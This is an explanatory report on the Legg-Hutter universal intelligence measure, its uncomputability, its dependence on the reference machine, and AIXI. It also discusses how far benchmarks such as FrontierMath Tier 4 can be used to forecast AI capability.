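# Computable proxies for general intelligence and their use in forecasting AI capability

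## What a general measure of intelligence would have to do

A general measure of intelligence would place any system that acts, whether a person, a dog, a chess program or a language model, on a single scale. Psychologists have tested human intelligence since Alfred Binet's test of 1905, but their scores compare a person with other people. Some computer scientists have looked for a scale that needs no comparison group, and the best-known proposal is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It starts from the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns this into a formula, which sums an agent's expected reward over every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight. No computer can evaluate that formula, so researchers have built proxies, which are computable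 quantities that should rise and fall with its value.

Forecasters would like to use a computable proxy for general intelligence to predict when AI systems will reach a given level of general ability, such as that of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Much of their current evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions that become less informative over time.

### How a fixed test wears out

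Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. It developed new problems with more than 60 mathematicians because older tests no longer separated the leading models. The best models solved less than 2% of the 300 problems. As scores rose, Epoch added a harder tier, Tier 4, on 11 July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems; each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A few days later, Wolf (2025) reported 6.3% in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, which is equivalent to three of the 48 problems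 that Epoch keeps private. Epoch's page of sample problems included a remark that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

Models took fourteen months to saturate FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, a record at the time, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that its successor, Claude Fable 5, scored 88%. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model's score as 97.6%. Astra also solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that each problem had been solved at least once by some model.

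Part of the climb came from repairs to the test. OpenAI had found more mistakes in the problems than expected, and Epoch ran an audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* documents the corrected version of June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. If most of these errors were in the answer key, a flawless mathematician could not have scored much above 60% on the original tier, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% and Fable 5's 88% are not directly comparable. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original tier, with solutions. This access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, at least, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others.

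Errors in a test can be fixed, but getting past its ceiling requires another test. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, so the next model can add at most 2.4 points, however much better it is. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, introduced Epoch's newer benchmark, which consists of 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, on a budget of 300 dollars per problem. Astra scored 3% on this benchmark, and there is no way to convert scores on one test into scores on the other.

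This has happened before, and over a wider range. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years earlier, children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on a grade-school exam and OpenAI's model scored 55%. By 2023 OpenAI's best model had no trouble with that exam. In October 2026 the newspaper credited an internal OpenAI model with solving several hundred open problems, which a percentage score on any of these tests cannot express.

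A full score in mathematics also doesn't measure how well a model does in other subjects. Epoch fits a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to results on many benchmarks, and it computes versions for separate subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

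A scale that avoids these problems would need an endless supply of tasks and a rule, fixed in advance, for how much each task counts. IQ is not such a scale, because it places a person within a population whose average is 100 by definition. Legg and Hutter point out that some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the population of machines changes as technology advances. An average over that population would be a poor baseline for comparing scores from different years.

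### Agents, environments and rewards

An endless supply of tasks has to be described in a common form. Legg and Hutter took this form from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. An agent is a system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a new reward, a number between 0 and 1.

Their everyday example is a game of tossing two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. A player who guesses right keeps both coins, and one who guesses wrong gets nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is either a dollar or zero. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess one.

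Now suppose the coins are bent so that each lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads then come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%. The agent that always guesses "one" does badly, while an agent that counts heads and changes its guess will soon do well. (Guessing "two" becomes the better choice once each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time.) With fair coins, the two agents are almost impossible to tell apart. A general measure has to detect the difference between them, so it needs more than one environment.

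The measure uses a reward because most agents do not understand instructions. People train dogs with treats for the same reason. The drawback, which Legg and Hutter acknowledge in the case of animals, is that a single score combines how well an agent works out what the task is with how well it does the task.

If a measure adds up rewards over time, its ranking of agents can depend on how long the test runs. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.95 for each round of delay. This limits how far ahead the agent has reason to plan, here to about 20 rounds, and for any such limit some task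 requires planning further ahead. Because looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but far too little for chess, a general measure cannot leave the choice of discount factor to the tester.

### Programs, and a question no program can answer

Legg and Hutter count every environment that a program can produce. A program is a finite list of instructions that can be written as a string of zeros and ones. A function is computable if some program, given any input, stops with the correct output. The coin game counts because a few lines of code can calculate the probability of each result and its reward from the player's guess.

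A universal machine is a computer that can run any program given to it as data. Alan Turing described one in 1936, and a laptop would be another if its memory were unlimited. Each bit string (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) can be treated as a program for such a machine, and together these programs include every environment that a computer could simulate. This gives an endless supply of tasks that nobody has to write.

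Some strings on the list, however, are programs that run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable as follows. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Then one could write a program D that reads a program's text and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "loops". When D is given its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H cannot exist. Running a program and waiting does not settle the question either, because a program that has run for a year may still stop the next day.

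### The length of the shortest program

The list of environments is infinite, so they cannot all count equally; equal weights on infinitely many items add up to infinity. The weights have to shrink along the list, and a natural way to shrink them is by complexity. Compare two strings of 32 bits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

10011011100001011010001110100110

A program for the regular string is "print 01 sixteen times". The irregular string looks like a record of coin tosses, and its shortest program seems to be "print" followed by the string itself. The two programs differ little in length here, but the difference grows quickly as the strings get longer. For a million bits of the regular pattern, the program only needs a larger number in place of "sixteen", which takes about 20 bits, while a million coin tosses need a program of about a million bits.

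The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A counting argument shows that most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits.

Program length depends on the computer, or on the programming language, and the one on which somebody chooses to measure it is the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Let K₁ be the complexity on one universal machine and K₂ the complexity on another. Then for every string x,

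|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two machines and not on x. The reason is that a program for machine 2 also runs on machine 1 if one puts an interpreter in front of it, a program that translates between the two. The interpreter has a fixed length, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, one for each direction. For strings of many millions of bits a constant of a few thousand hardly matters. For the 32-bit strings above it matters more than everything else, and one could design a machine on which the irregular string has a program one bit long.

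K is also uncomputable. Suppose a program could find K for any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a million bits. That program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. The length of any program that prints a string is still an upper bound on that string's K.

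### Weighing programs by tossing coins

Each program's weight is the chance of producing it at random. Suppose the reference machine reads random bits, one fair coin toss per bit, until it has read a complete program. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ, so a given 10-bit program comes up on average once in 1,024 attempts and a given 20-bit program about once in a million. This weighting is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s for a different purpose, predicting the next symbol in a sequence.

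No program may be the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to no more than one. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 satisfy this, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the rule favours simple environments without excluding any. In the coin game, a version with fair coins needs a shorter program than one in which each coin lands heads with probability 0.7316, because the second program has to contain those digits.

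Human intelligence tests already rely on simplicity. In Raven's progressive matrices, a person has to continue a series of shapes. Legg and Hutter observe that many rules fit the shapes on the page, and that the correct answer comes from the simplest of them. This is a reason to prefer simple patterns, but it does not prove that each additional bit of complexity should exactly halve a pattern's weight.

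### From a measure to a date

A measure of intelligence is the quantity that a definition specifies, such as universal intelligence. A proxy is a computable stand-in for that quantity, and a forecast uses the proxy's past values to predict when a future event will happen. Public debate tends to confuse the three. At the launch of Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence to "about this time". Astra had just saturated ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, in one of its two test configurations. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the benchmark's organisers said saturating it does not prove general intelligence, because closed and deterministic puzzles leave out the open-endedness of the real world. They were objecting to the inference from proxy to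 measure, and the objection would hold even if someone had forecast Astra's score exactly.

The same goes for Tier 4. A forecaster who had correctly predicted that it would saturate in September 2026 would still have had no basis for predicting when AI would match people at most cognitive work. That prediction requires calibration, which means establishing which score on the proxy corresponds to which level of general capability, and with what error. Proxies close to the mathematical definition have an endless supply of tasks, but the mathematics doesn't determine where human ability falls on their scales. Proxies built from human tasks have human reference points but a limited supply of questions. The rest of this report examines whether either kind can be used to turn a score into a date.

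## The Legg-Hutter definition and why it cannot be computed

Legg and Hutter based their definition on features shared by informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) puts the number they surveyed at about 70. Binet wrote about judgement and adapting oneself to circumstances. W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems, and David Wechsler defined it as a capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Nearly all the definitions describe an individual interacting with something outside itself. Most mention success, which requires a goal, and many stress learning, which matters only if the individual cannot foresee every situation. Legg and Hutter combined these features to define intelligence as the "ability to achieve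 goals in a wide range of environments".

Other definitions list abilities. A statement signed by 52 experts, for example, names reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning, among others. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities. An agent that cannot plan gets less reward wherever planning helps, so it scores lower even though the definition doesn't mention planning. The measure can also reflect abilities that humans don't have. But it depends only on an agent's results, so a gigantic look-up table of good actions would score as high as a system that works them out. Legg and Hutter accept this.

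### The formula

They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

The agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. It can be a program or a person pressing keys. An environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. E contains every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate and whose total reward can never exceed 1. These environments can still behave randomly, as the coin game does.

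V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Strictly, Legg and Hutter number the environments and take the complexity of μ's number. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight from the universal prior.

Legg and Hutter limit total reward to 1 instead of using a discount factor, so the relative value of early and late rewards depends on the environment. In one of their examples, the agent receives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ in round k if its action differs from its previous one, and 0 otherwise. Critics objected that the real world has no such limit. Legg and Hutter replied that the real world has no built-in rewards either. Some goal system has to interpret the state of the world as good or bad for the agent, and the limit applies to the rewards that system assigns. They treat the system as part of the environment for convenience.

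Because the weights add up to no more than 1, the score lies between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a slightly different version, with discounted rewards and a larger set of environments. They show that no agent reaches either end of the scale, because one environment gives full reward whatever the agent does and another never gives any. The lowest score belongs to an agent that is as good at avoiding reward as the best agent is at getting it. An agent that acts at random scores 1/2 under a suitably symmetric weighting. Some scores between the lowest and highest may also be impossible. If an environment in which the first action decides between full reward and none had 99.9% of the weight, no agent could score between 0.001 and 0.999.

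### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the formula against simple agents whose ranking by intelligence seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities, even obvious ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It earns a high reward in the chess environment, but can do nothing in the others, and the chess environment has a small weight.

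A basic learner does better than both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. 90% of the time it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner cannot master the alternating game above, because its table doesn't include its own previous action. A version that stores the last two rounds can, so it ranks higher.

Looking ahead raises the score again. In another example, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting in round k gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴. Climbing gives no reward, but in the next round the agent slides down and receives sixteen times the reward for resting in that round. Over the two rounds, climbing yields more than five times as much reward as resting twice. An agent that maximises the sum of the next two rewards therefore climbs, while one that maximises only the next reward climbs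 only by accident.

Legg and Hutter argued for these rankings without calculating any agent's score. The better agent in each pair wins "in general", but not in every environment. For any deterministic agent program, one can write an environment that runs a copy of it and gives reward only when the agent acts differently from the copy. No program therefore beats every other program in every environment, and the ranking depends on how the environments are weighted. Legg and Hutter also could not say where a human would rank. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they thought that some machine learning algorithms might score comparably. A forecaster would first need a human score to predict when machines will pass humans on this scale.

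AIXI, an agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible Υ, provided that AIXI and the score use the same reference machine. AIXI starts with the universal prior's weight for every environment. After each round it shifts weight towards the environments in which the latest observation and reward were likely. It then considers every possible course of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the current weights. AIXI scores highest by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had modelled on AIXI, so its score is not independent evidence that the formula captures intelligence.

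Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute AIXI's policy. Suppose some program did. Then a slightly longer program could run it to create an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent takes AIXI's action, and a reward of 1 in every round after the first deviation. In this environment, AIXI would follow its own policy and receive no reward, so the reward it expects from continuing would gradually fall toward zero. But AIXI gives this environment a positive weight from the start, and the history never contradicts it, so the expected reward from deviating is always at least that weight. Eventually this exceeds the expected reward from continuing, and AIXI would have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

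However, programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. If rewards are discounted, a look-up table of AIXI's first actions is enough, because later rounds hardly count. At a discount factor of 0.95, the rounds after the ninetieth carry less than 1% of the total weight. Even if the environment had only two possible responses in each round, the table would need about 10²⁷ entries. No single program can compute the correct entries for tables of every length.

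### An agent that wins on one environment in three

The weights can produce a result that looks wrong. Suppose that there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 7 bits, and two agents earned the following rewards:

| Complexity | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 7 bits | 1/128 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
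| Weighted score | | 0.238 | 0.213 |

Agent B does far better than A in two of the three environments, and its average reward is 0.8 against A's 0.4, but A has the higher score. Even if B earned the full reward in both of the longer environments, its score would reach only 0.220, which is still below A's. *Universal Intelligence* presents the score as a measure of success in a wide range of environments, but here the agent that does well in a narrower range scores higher. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects more generally that the universal prior gives the simplest problems a very high weight, and that environments are chosen without any actual measure of difficulty.

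Legg and Hutter considered weighting environments by difficulty and decided against it. A very complex environment can still give the full reward whatever the agent does, in which case its complexity doesn't make the task harder. They wanted the weights to express how plausible an environment is to an agent that knows nothing yet. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Preferring the simple rule can go wrong. In one example, a questioner offers a player twenty 10-dollar notes, one at a time. The player gets each note by answering "yes" and has every reason to continue, but the questioner will shoot anyone who answers "yes" in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hasn't seen the pattern might answer "no" in that round and survive. A good measure should reward the player who sees the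 pattern, at least on average, and simplicity weights are meant to do that. On this view, A is the better choice for an unknown world, because that world is most probably the 2-bit one.

The example also leaves out nearly all environments. Up to 88 environments of 7 bits could be added to the two shorter ones before the total weight exceeds 1. Each added environment in which B scores 0.8 higher than A shifts the difference in their totals by 0.00625 in B's favor, so five of them would put B ahead. An agent can therefore make up for a low score in one simple environment if there are enough longer ones and it does well in most of them.

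So the ranking is coherent as a bet on an unknown world, but I think it is a defect for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, because the tasks that forecasters care about are long programs. If the rules of chess take 300 bits, which is probably an underestimate, the chess environment has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. If an agent went from novice to world champion and improved at nothing else, its score would change only after the ninetieth decimal place. In practice, an agent that got better at law or engineering would probably get better at many simple environments too, but its score would then rise almost entirely because of those side effects.

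### Goertzel's version

One response is to change the weights. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes pragmatic general intelligence, a measure that separates goals from environments. In Legg and Hutter's formula, each environment includes its own goal because it determines the rewards. Goertzel uses one probability distribution over environments and another over goals, and neither has to be the universal prior. An agent's score is its expected performance across goals and environments drawn from these distributions, over the time-scale natural to each goal.

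With equal weights on the three environments above, B would win by 0.8 to 0.4. A tester could also put most of the weight on environments that resemble offices and laboratories, which would bring the score closer to what forecasters want to know. Choosing different weights would also remove some of the uncomputability. The tester does not need to know K if they choose a distribution that a program can sample from and environments that always respond in time.

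The choice of distribution is hard to defend. Two testers with different distributions can rank the same agents in opposite orders, and a tester who wants a particular result can look for weights that produce it. Legg and Hutter rejected a free discount factor because they wanted a single definition rather than a family of them. Their own definition doesn't quite meet this standard, since K depends on the reference machine, but Goertzel's leaves far more to the tester.

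Goertzel also defines an efficient variant, which divides performance by the computational effort spent on each goal. If B used three times as much computation as A, its score would fall from 0.8 to 0.27 and A would lead again. Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in the definition. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. Efficiency does affect when AI will be cheap enough to replace human labour, but I think forecasters can account for costs separately, after measuring ability.

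### Four obstacles to computing the score

Legg and Hutter knew that no program could compute Υ, and they defended the definition by comparing it to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, but if a fixed set of checks defined randomness, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter concluded that one should define the concept as strongly as possible and accept that tests of it will fall short. Several separate obstacles prevent Υ from being computed, and how far a test falls short depends on them.

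The best-known obstacle is that K is uncomputable, so a tester has to use the shortest program found so far. If somebody found a 4-bit program for the 7-bit environment in the table, that environment's weight would rise from 1/128 to 1/16. A's score would become 0.244 and B's 0.263, so B would overtake A even though neither agent had changed.

Even if K were known, some environment programs would never finish calculating a response to the agent's action. The tester cannot distinguish these programs from slow ones because of the halting problem. E is supposed to contain only environments that always produce proper probabilities for the next response. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that no algorithm can determine which programs do this. Researchers therefore work with a larger set that includes the defective programs, and they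 have to decide what value to assign when a program stops responding.

That decision can reverse a ranking. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a cautious action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives 2, but each risky action has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward counts half, and each later one counts half as much as the one before. If silence means no further reward, an agent that always plays safe expects 1, and an agent that always takes the risk expects 2/3. A tester who ignored the runs that ended would give the risky agent a score of 2. Treating silence as the agent's death is common, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for it and consider it equally natural to treat silence as ignorance about what comes next.

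The limit on total reward is also a problem, because no program can check in general whether an environment obeys it. For any program p, we can write an environment that simulates p one step per round and gives no reward while p is running. If p stops, the environment gives a reward of 1 in each of the next two rounds. Its total reward exceeds the limit exactly when p stops, so a reliable check of the limit would solve the halting problem. This obstacle is the easiest to remove. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) mentions the option of capping the size of the nth reward at 2⁻ⁿ, which keeps the total within the limit. But the rewards after the tenth round would then add up to less than 0.001, so the explorer from the previous section, which needed 80 rounds to find the best policy, would gain almost nothing from having found it.

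Finally, the sum has infinitely many terms, and a tester who stops early cannot know how much weight remains, because no program can calculate the total weight of all environments. After a million environments, the rest might still carry half the weight or almost none of it. If the tester knew the remaining weight, they could limit the error from stopping early, since no agent can earn more than that weight from the remaining environments.

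### What a tester could confirm

A program can approach some uncomputable quantities from one side. For example, a program that searches for ever shorter descriptions produces estimates of K that only fall, so the corresponding estimates of the weight only rise. Other quantities are only limit computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value but may move up and down on the way. Leike and Hutter compare this to an algorithm that one can interrupt at any time for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close if the program has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

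AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not even limit computable. Leike and Hutter give two reasons, though some of their proofs of such limits apply only to particular reference machines. First, it is hard to establish that two actions are equally good, even though choosing between them is then easy. Second, the original definition counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless series of zeros, the original definition prefers the second. Leike and Hutter fixed both problems by accepting actions within a small margin of the best and by counting every reward received, whether or not the environment later stops. The resulting agent is limit computable.

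When every reward counts and rewards are never negative, running an environment for another round can only add to the total. Leike and Hutter use this step for the best value that any agent could achieve. It also applies to the score of a given agent, as long as the agent is itself a program and the discounting is computable. A tester can then approximate Υ from below, because the estimate can only rise as the tester finds shorter programs, runs the environments for longer, and includes more environments. This argument needs the larger set, with environments that may stop. It fails for Legg and Hutter's original set because a tester can never be sure in general that a program belongs to it.

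| Quantity | How a program can approach it | What a long enough run can establish |
|---|---|---|
| K of an environment | From above | That K is at most some value |
| Weight of an environment | From below | That the weight is at least some value |
| Limit on total reward | By searching for a breach | That an environment breaks the limit |
| Υ of an agent that is a program, counting every reward | From below | That Υ is above some value |
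| An action close to AIXI's best | With revisions in either direction | Nothing final |

Suppose forecasters had agreed that an Υ of 0.5 marks human-level ability. A tester runs the procedure on a new system, and the lower bound is 0.31 after a day and 0.38 after a year. If the true score is 0.52, the bound will eventually pass 0.5 and prove that the system has reached the threshold, but no program can calculate in advance how long that will take. If the true score is 0.45, the bound will keep rising without ever reaching 0.5, and the tester can never conclude from it that the system has failed. The procedure can prove that an agent has passed a given score, but in general it cannot prove that an agent has not.

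High enough scores are an exception, because the weights cannot add up to more than 1, so any weight an agent fails to turn into reward lowers the highest score it can reach. If the complexities in the table of three environments are taken as known, A turned 0.238 of a total weight of 0.320 into reward and lost 0.082. Its Υ over all environments therefore lies between 0.238 and 0.918, and B's lies between 0.213 and 0.893. Testing more environments raises the lower ends and reduces the upper ends, but the ranges never close completely, because the upper ends assume a total weight of 1 and the actual total is less. Two agents whose true scores are close will have overlapping ranges however long the tester continues. These bounds also hold only for the reference machine on which the tester measured the programs.

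## How the choice of reference machine changes the score

On the three environments of the last section, agent A scored 0.238 and agent B 0.213, because A does best in the environment with the shortest program. Which program is shortest depends on the reference machine. Suppose on a second machine the first environment takes 4 bits and the second takes 2, while the third still takes 7. A then scores 0.9/16 + 0.2/4 + 0.1/128 = 0.107, and B scores 0.6/16 + 0.9/4 + 0.9/128 = 0.270. Changing only the reference machine gives B more than twice A's score.

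The invariance theorem does not rule this out. It limits the difference between K on two machines to a constant c, and in the example no complexity changes by more than 2 bits. But K is an exponent in the formula for the score, so a shift of c bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^c. If the interpreter between two programming languages takes 1,000 bits, that factor is about 10³⁰¹, which is too large to usefully limit scores that all lie between 0 and 1.

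For strings, the constant matters less as the strings get longer. Universal intelligence has no quantity like string length that grows and makes the constant negligible. Hibbard (2008) observes in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that, on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. The environments with the most weight have short programs, and a constant of a few hundred bits can exceed their whole complexity.

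A is certain to stay ahead of B after a change of machine only if the sum of A's advantages over B, each multiplied by its environment's weight, is more than 4^c times the same sum for B's advantages over A. This is because the change can divide the first sum by up to 2^c and multiply the second by up to 2^c. For c = 10, the ratio would have to exceed a million. In the example, the sums are 0.075 and 0.05, a ratio of 1.5, and shifting two of the complexities by one bit each is enough to put B ahead.

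### A machine built around one environment

Legg and Hutter warned that the reference machine can affect how agents rank and mentioned limiting its complexity. Hibbard proved that some constraint is necessary by showing that, for any environment and any margin, there is a universal machine on which every agent's score equals half its expected reward in that environment, plus an amount smaller than the margin.

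A reference machine can be built to favor chess. On this machine, the program "1" produces the chess environment. Programs that start with one to ten zeros and then a 1 never stop. If a program starts with eleven zeros, the machine runs the rest of it as an ordinary machine would. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together weigh less than 0.001. Deep Blue, which scores almost nothing on an ordinary machine, gets close to 0.5 on this one if it earns nearly the full reward at chess. An agent that excels at everything else but always loses at chess scores less than 0.001. The machine is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program with eleven zeros added to the front.

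The choice of reference machine can make even AIXI score lower than another agent. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's possible actions in the first n rounds. In those rounds, it gives AIXI no reward and another agent the full reward. If the early rounds carry most of the value, the other agent can outscore AIXI on a reference machine built around that environment, as long as AIXI still uses a different machine.

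### Machines on which all agents tie

Hibbard's other result is about finite environments. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits, which would make it a finite-state machine, and adapts the measure to such machines. Given its current state and the agent's action, an environment produces an observation and a reward and moves to another state. All environments with the same number of states have equal weight. Hibbard also requires that an environment never return to an earlier state, and that the test end before the environment reaches a final state. Under these conditions, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

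Suppose there are two rounds, two actions (left and right) and rewards of 0 or 1. An environment then specifies four rewards, one for each action in each round, so there are 16 environments if we ignore observations. An agent that always goes left averages 1/2 per round across these environments. So does an agent that repeats an action if it earned a reward of 1 and otherwise switches. For every environment that rewards left in the second round, there is another that differs only in not rewarding it, so the outcome of the first round doesn't help an agent choose in the second.

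Critics had already used an older no-free-lunch theorem, about optimisation methods, to argue that universal intelligence was impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that such theorems assume equal weights, while their measure uses unequal ones. The same reply applies to Hibbard's result, but it means that every difference between agents' scores comes from the weights. Hibbard also argues that his no-repetition condition is realistic, because the second law of thermodynamics keeps the physical world from repeating a state exactly. A useful measure therefore has to favour environments in which the past is a guide to the future, and someone has to choose how strongly it favours them.

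Hibbard also wondered whether some universal machine would make all agents tie in Legg and Hutter's own measure. He thought it could be done if the measure counted every program, even when several produce the same environment. Leike and Hutter built a machine of this kind, and call the weighting it produces the indifference prior. Every program on it starts with m extra bits. If the kth bit is 1, the machine swaps the two possible actions in round k before the environment receives the agent's choice. All combinations of extra bits have equal weight, so every sequence of actions has the same effect on average. If rewards after round m do not count, all agents have the same score. With a discount factor of 0.95 and m = 90, all scores are within 0.01 of each other.

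Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the exact tie disappears if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

### The dogmatic prior

Changing the reference machine can also damage AIXI's behaviour. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an agent's universal intelligence equals its expected reward in a weighted mixture of all environments. AIXI maximises this quantity for the weights it starts with. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is a set of weights that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they choose.

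The construction uses a policy that a program can follow, such as always doing nothing, and an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows that policy. After the first deviation, the environment never gives reward again, an outcome called hell. The new weighting puts 1/2 on this environment and multiplies all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

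While AIXI follows the policy, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, AIXI stays 99% confident that a deviation leads to hell, so it expects less than 0.01 future reward from any other action. AIXI provably keeps to the policy whenever the policy's expected future reward, under the ordinary weights, exceeds ε.

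If the policy predicts one bit in three correctly, so does an AIXI with this prior, while random guessing gets half right. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences if it looks only one round ahead. With a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, whereas a pure predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed. The predictor can therefore recover from a poor universal prior, and changing the reference machine adds only a constant to the limit on its errors.

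The machine behind the dogmatic prior is close to an ordinary one. For ε = 0.01, it can run any ordinary program with 7 extra bits. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, an ordinary machine needs an interpreter that contains the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and a policy of doing nothing takes few bits to describe.

### What this does to the scores

Leike and Hutter's results about scores hold for their discounted version of the measure, with finitely many actions and observations. One theorem says that on a single reference machine, for any agent, computable or not, and any margin, some program scores within that margin of the agent. In other words, the scores of computable agents are dense in the set of all scores. That set can still have gaps, as in the last section's example.

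The proof uses the look-up table from the last section. Legg and Hutter had speculated that computable agents might face an upper limit on their scores, and that if humans exceeded a limit on feasible machines, they would have to contain an incomputable element. With discounting, the theorem rules out any limit on computable agents below AIXI's score, although the tables would be far too large to build.

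The theorem also applies at the bottom of the scale. Some program scores almost as low as possible, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate it. So for any reference machine and any margin, there is a second machine such that an AIXI built on the second scores within that margin of the minimum when measured on the first.

The tester can also keep AIXI fixed and change how the measure weights environments. For any AIXI and any ε above zero, there is a weighting under which AIXI scores at most ε while the best agent scores at least 1 − ε. It puts nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Conversely, for any computable policy and any chosen margin, there is a weighting that brings the policy within that margin of the top score. Leike and Hutter again use an agent that does nothing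 as their example.

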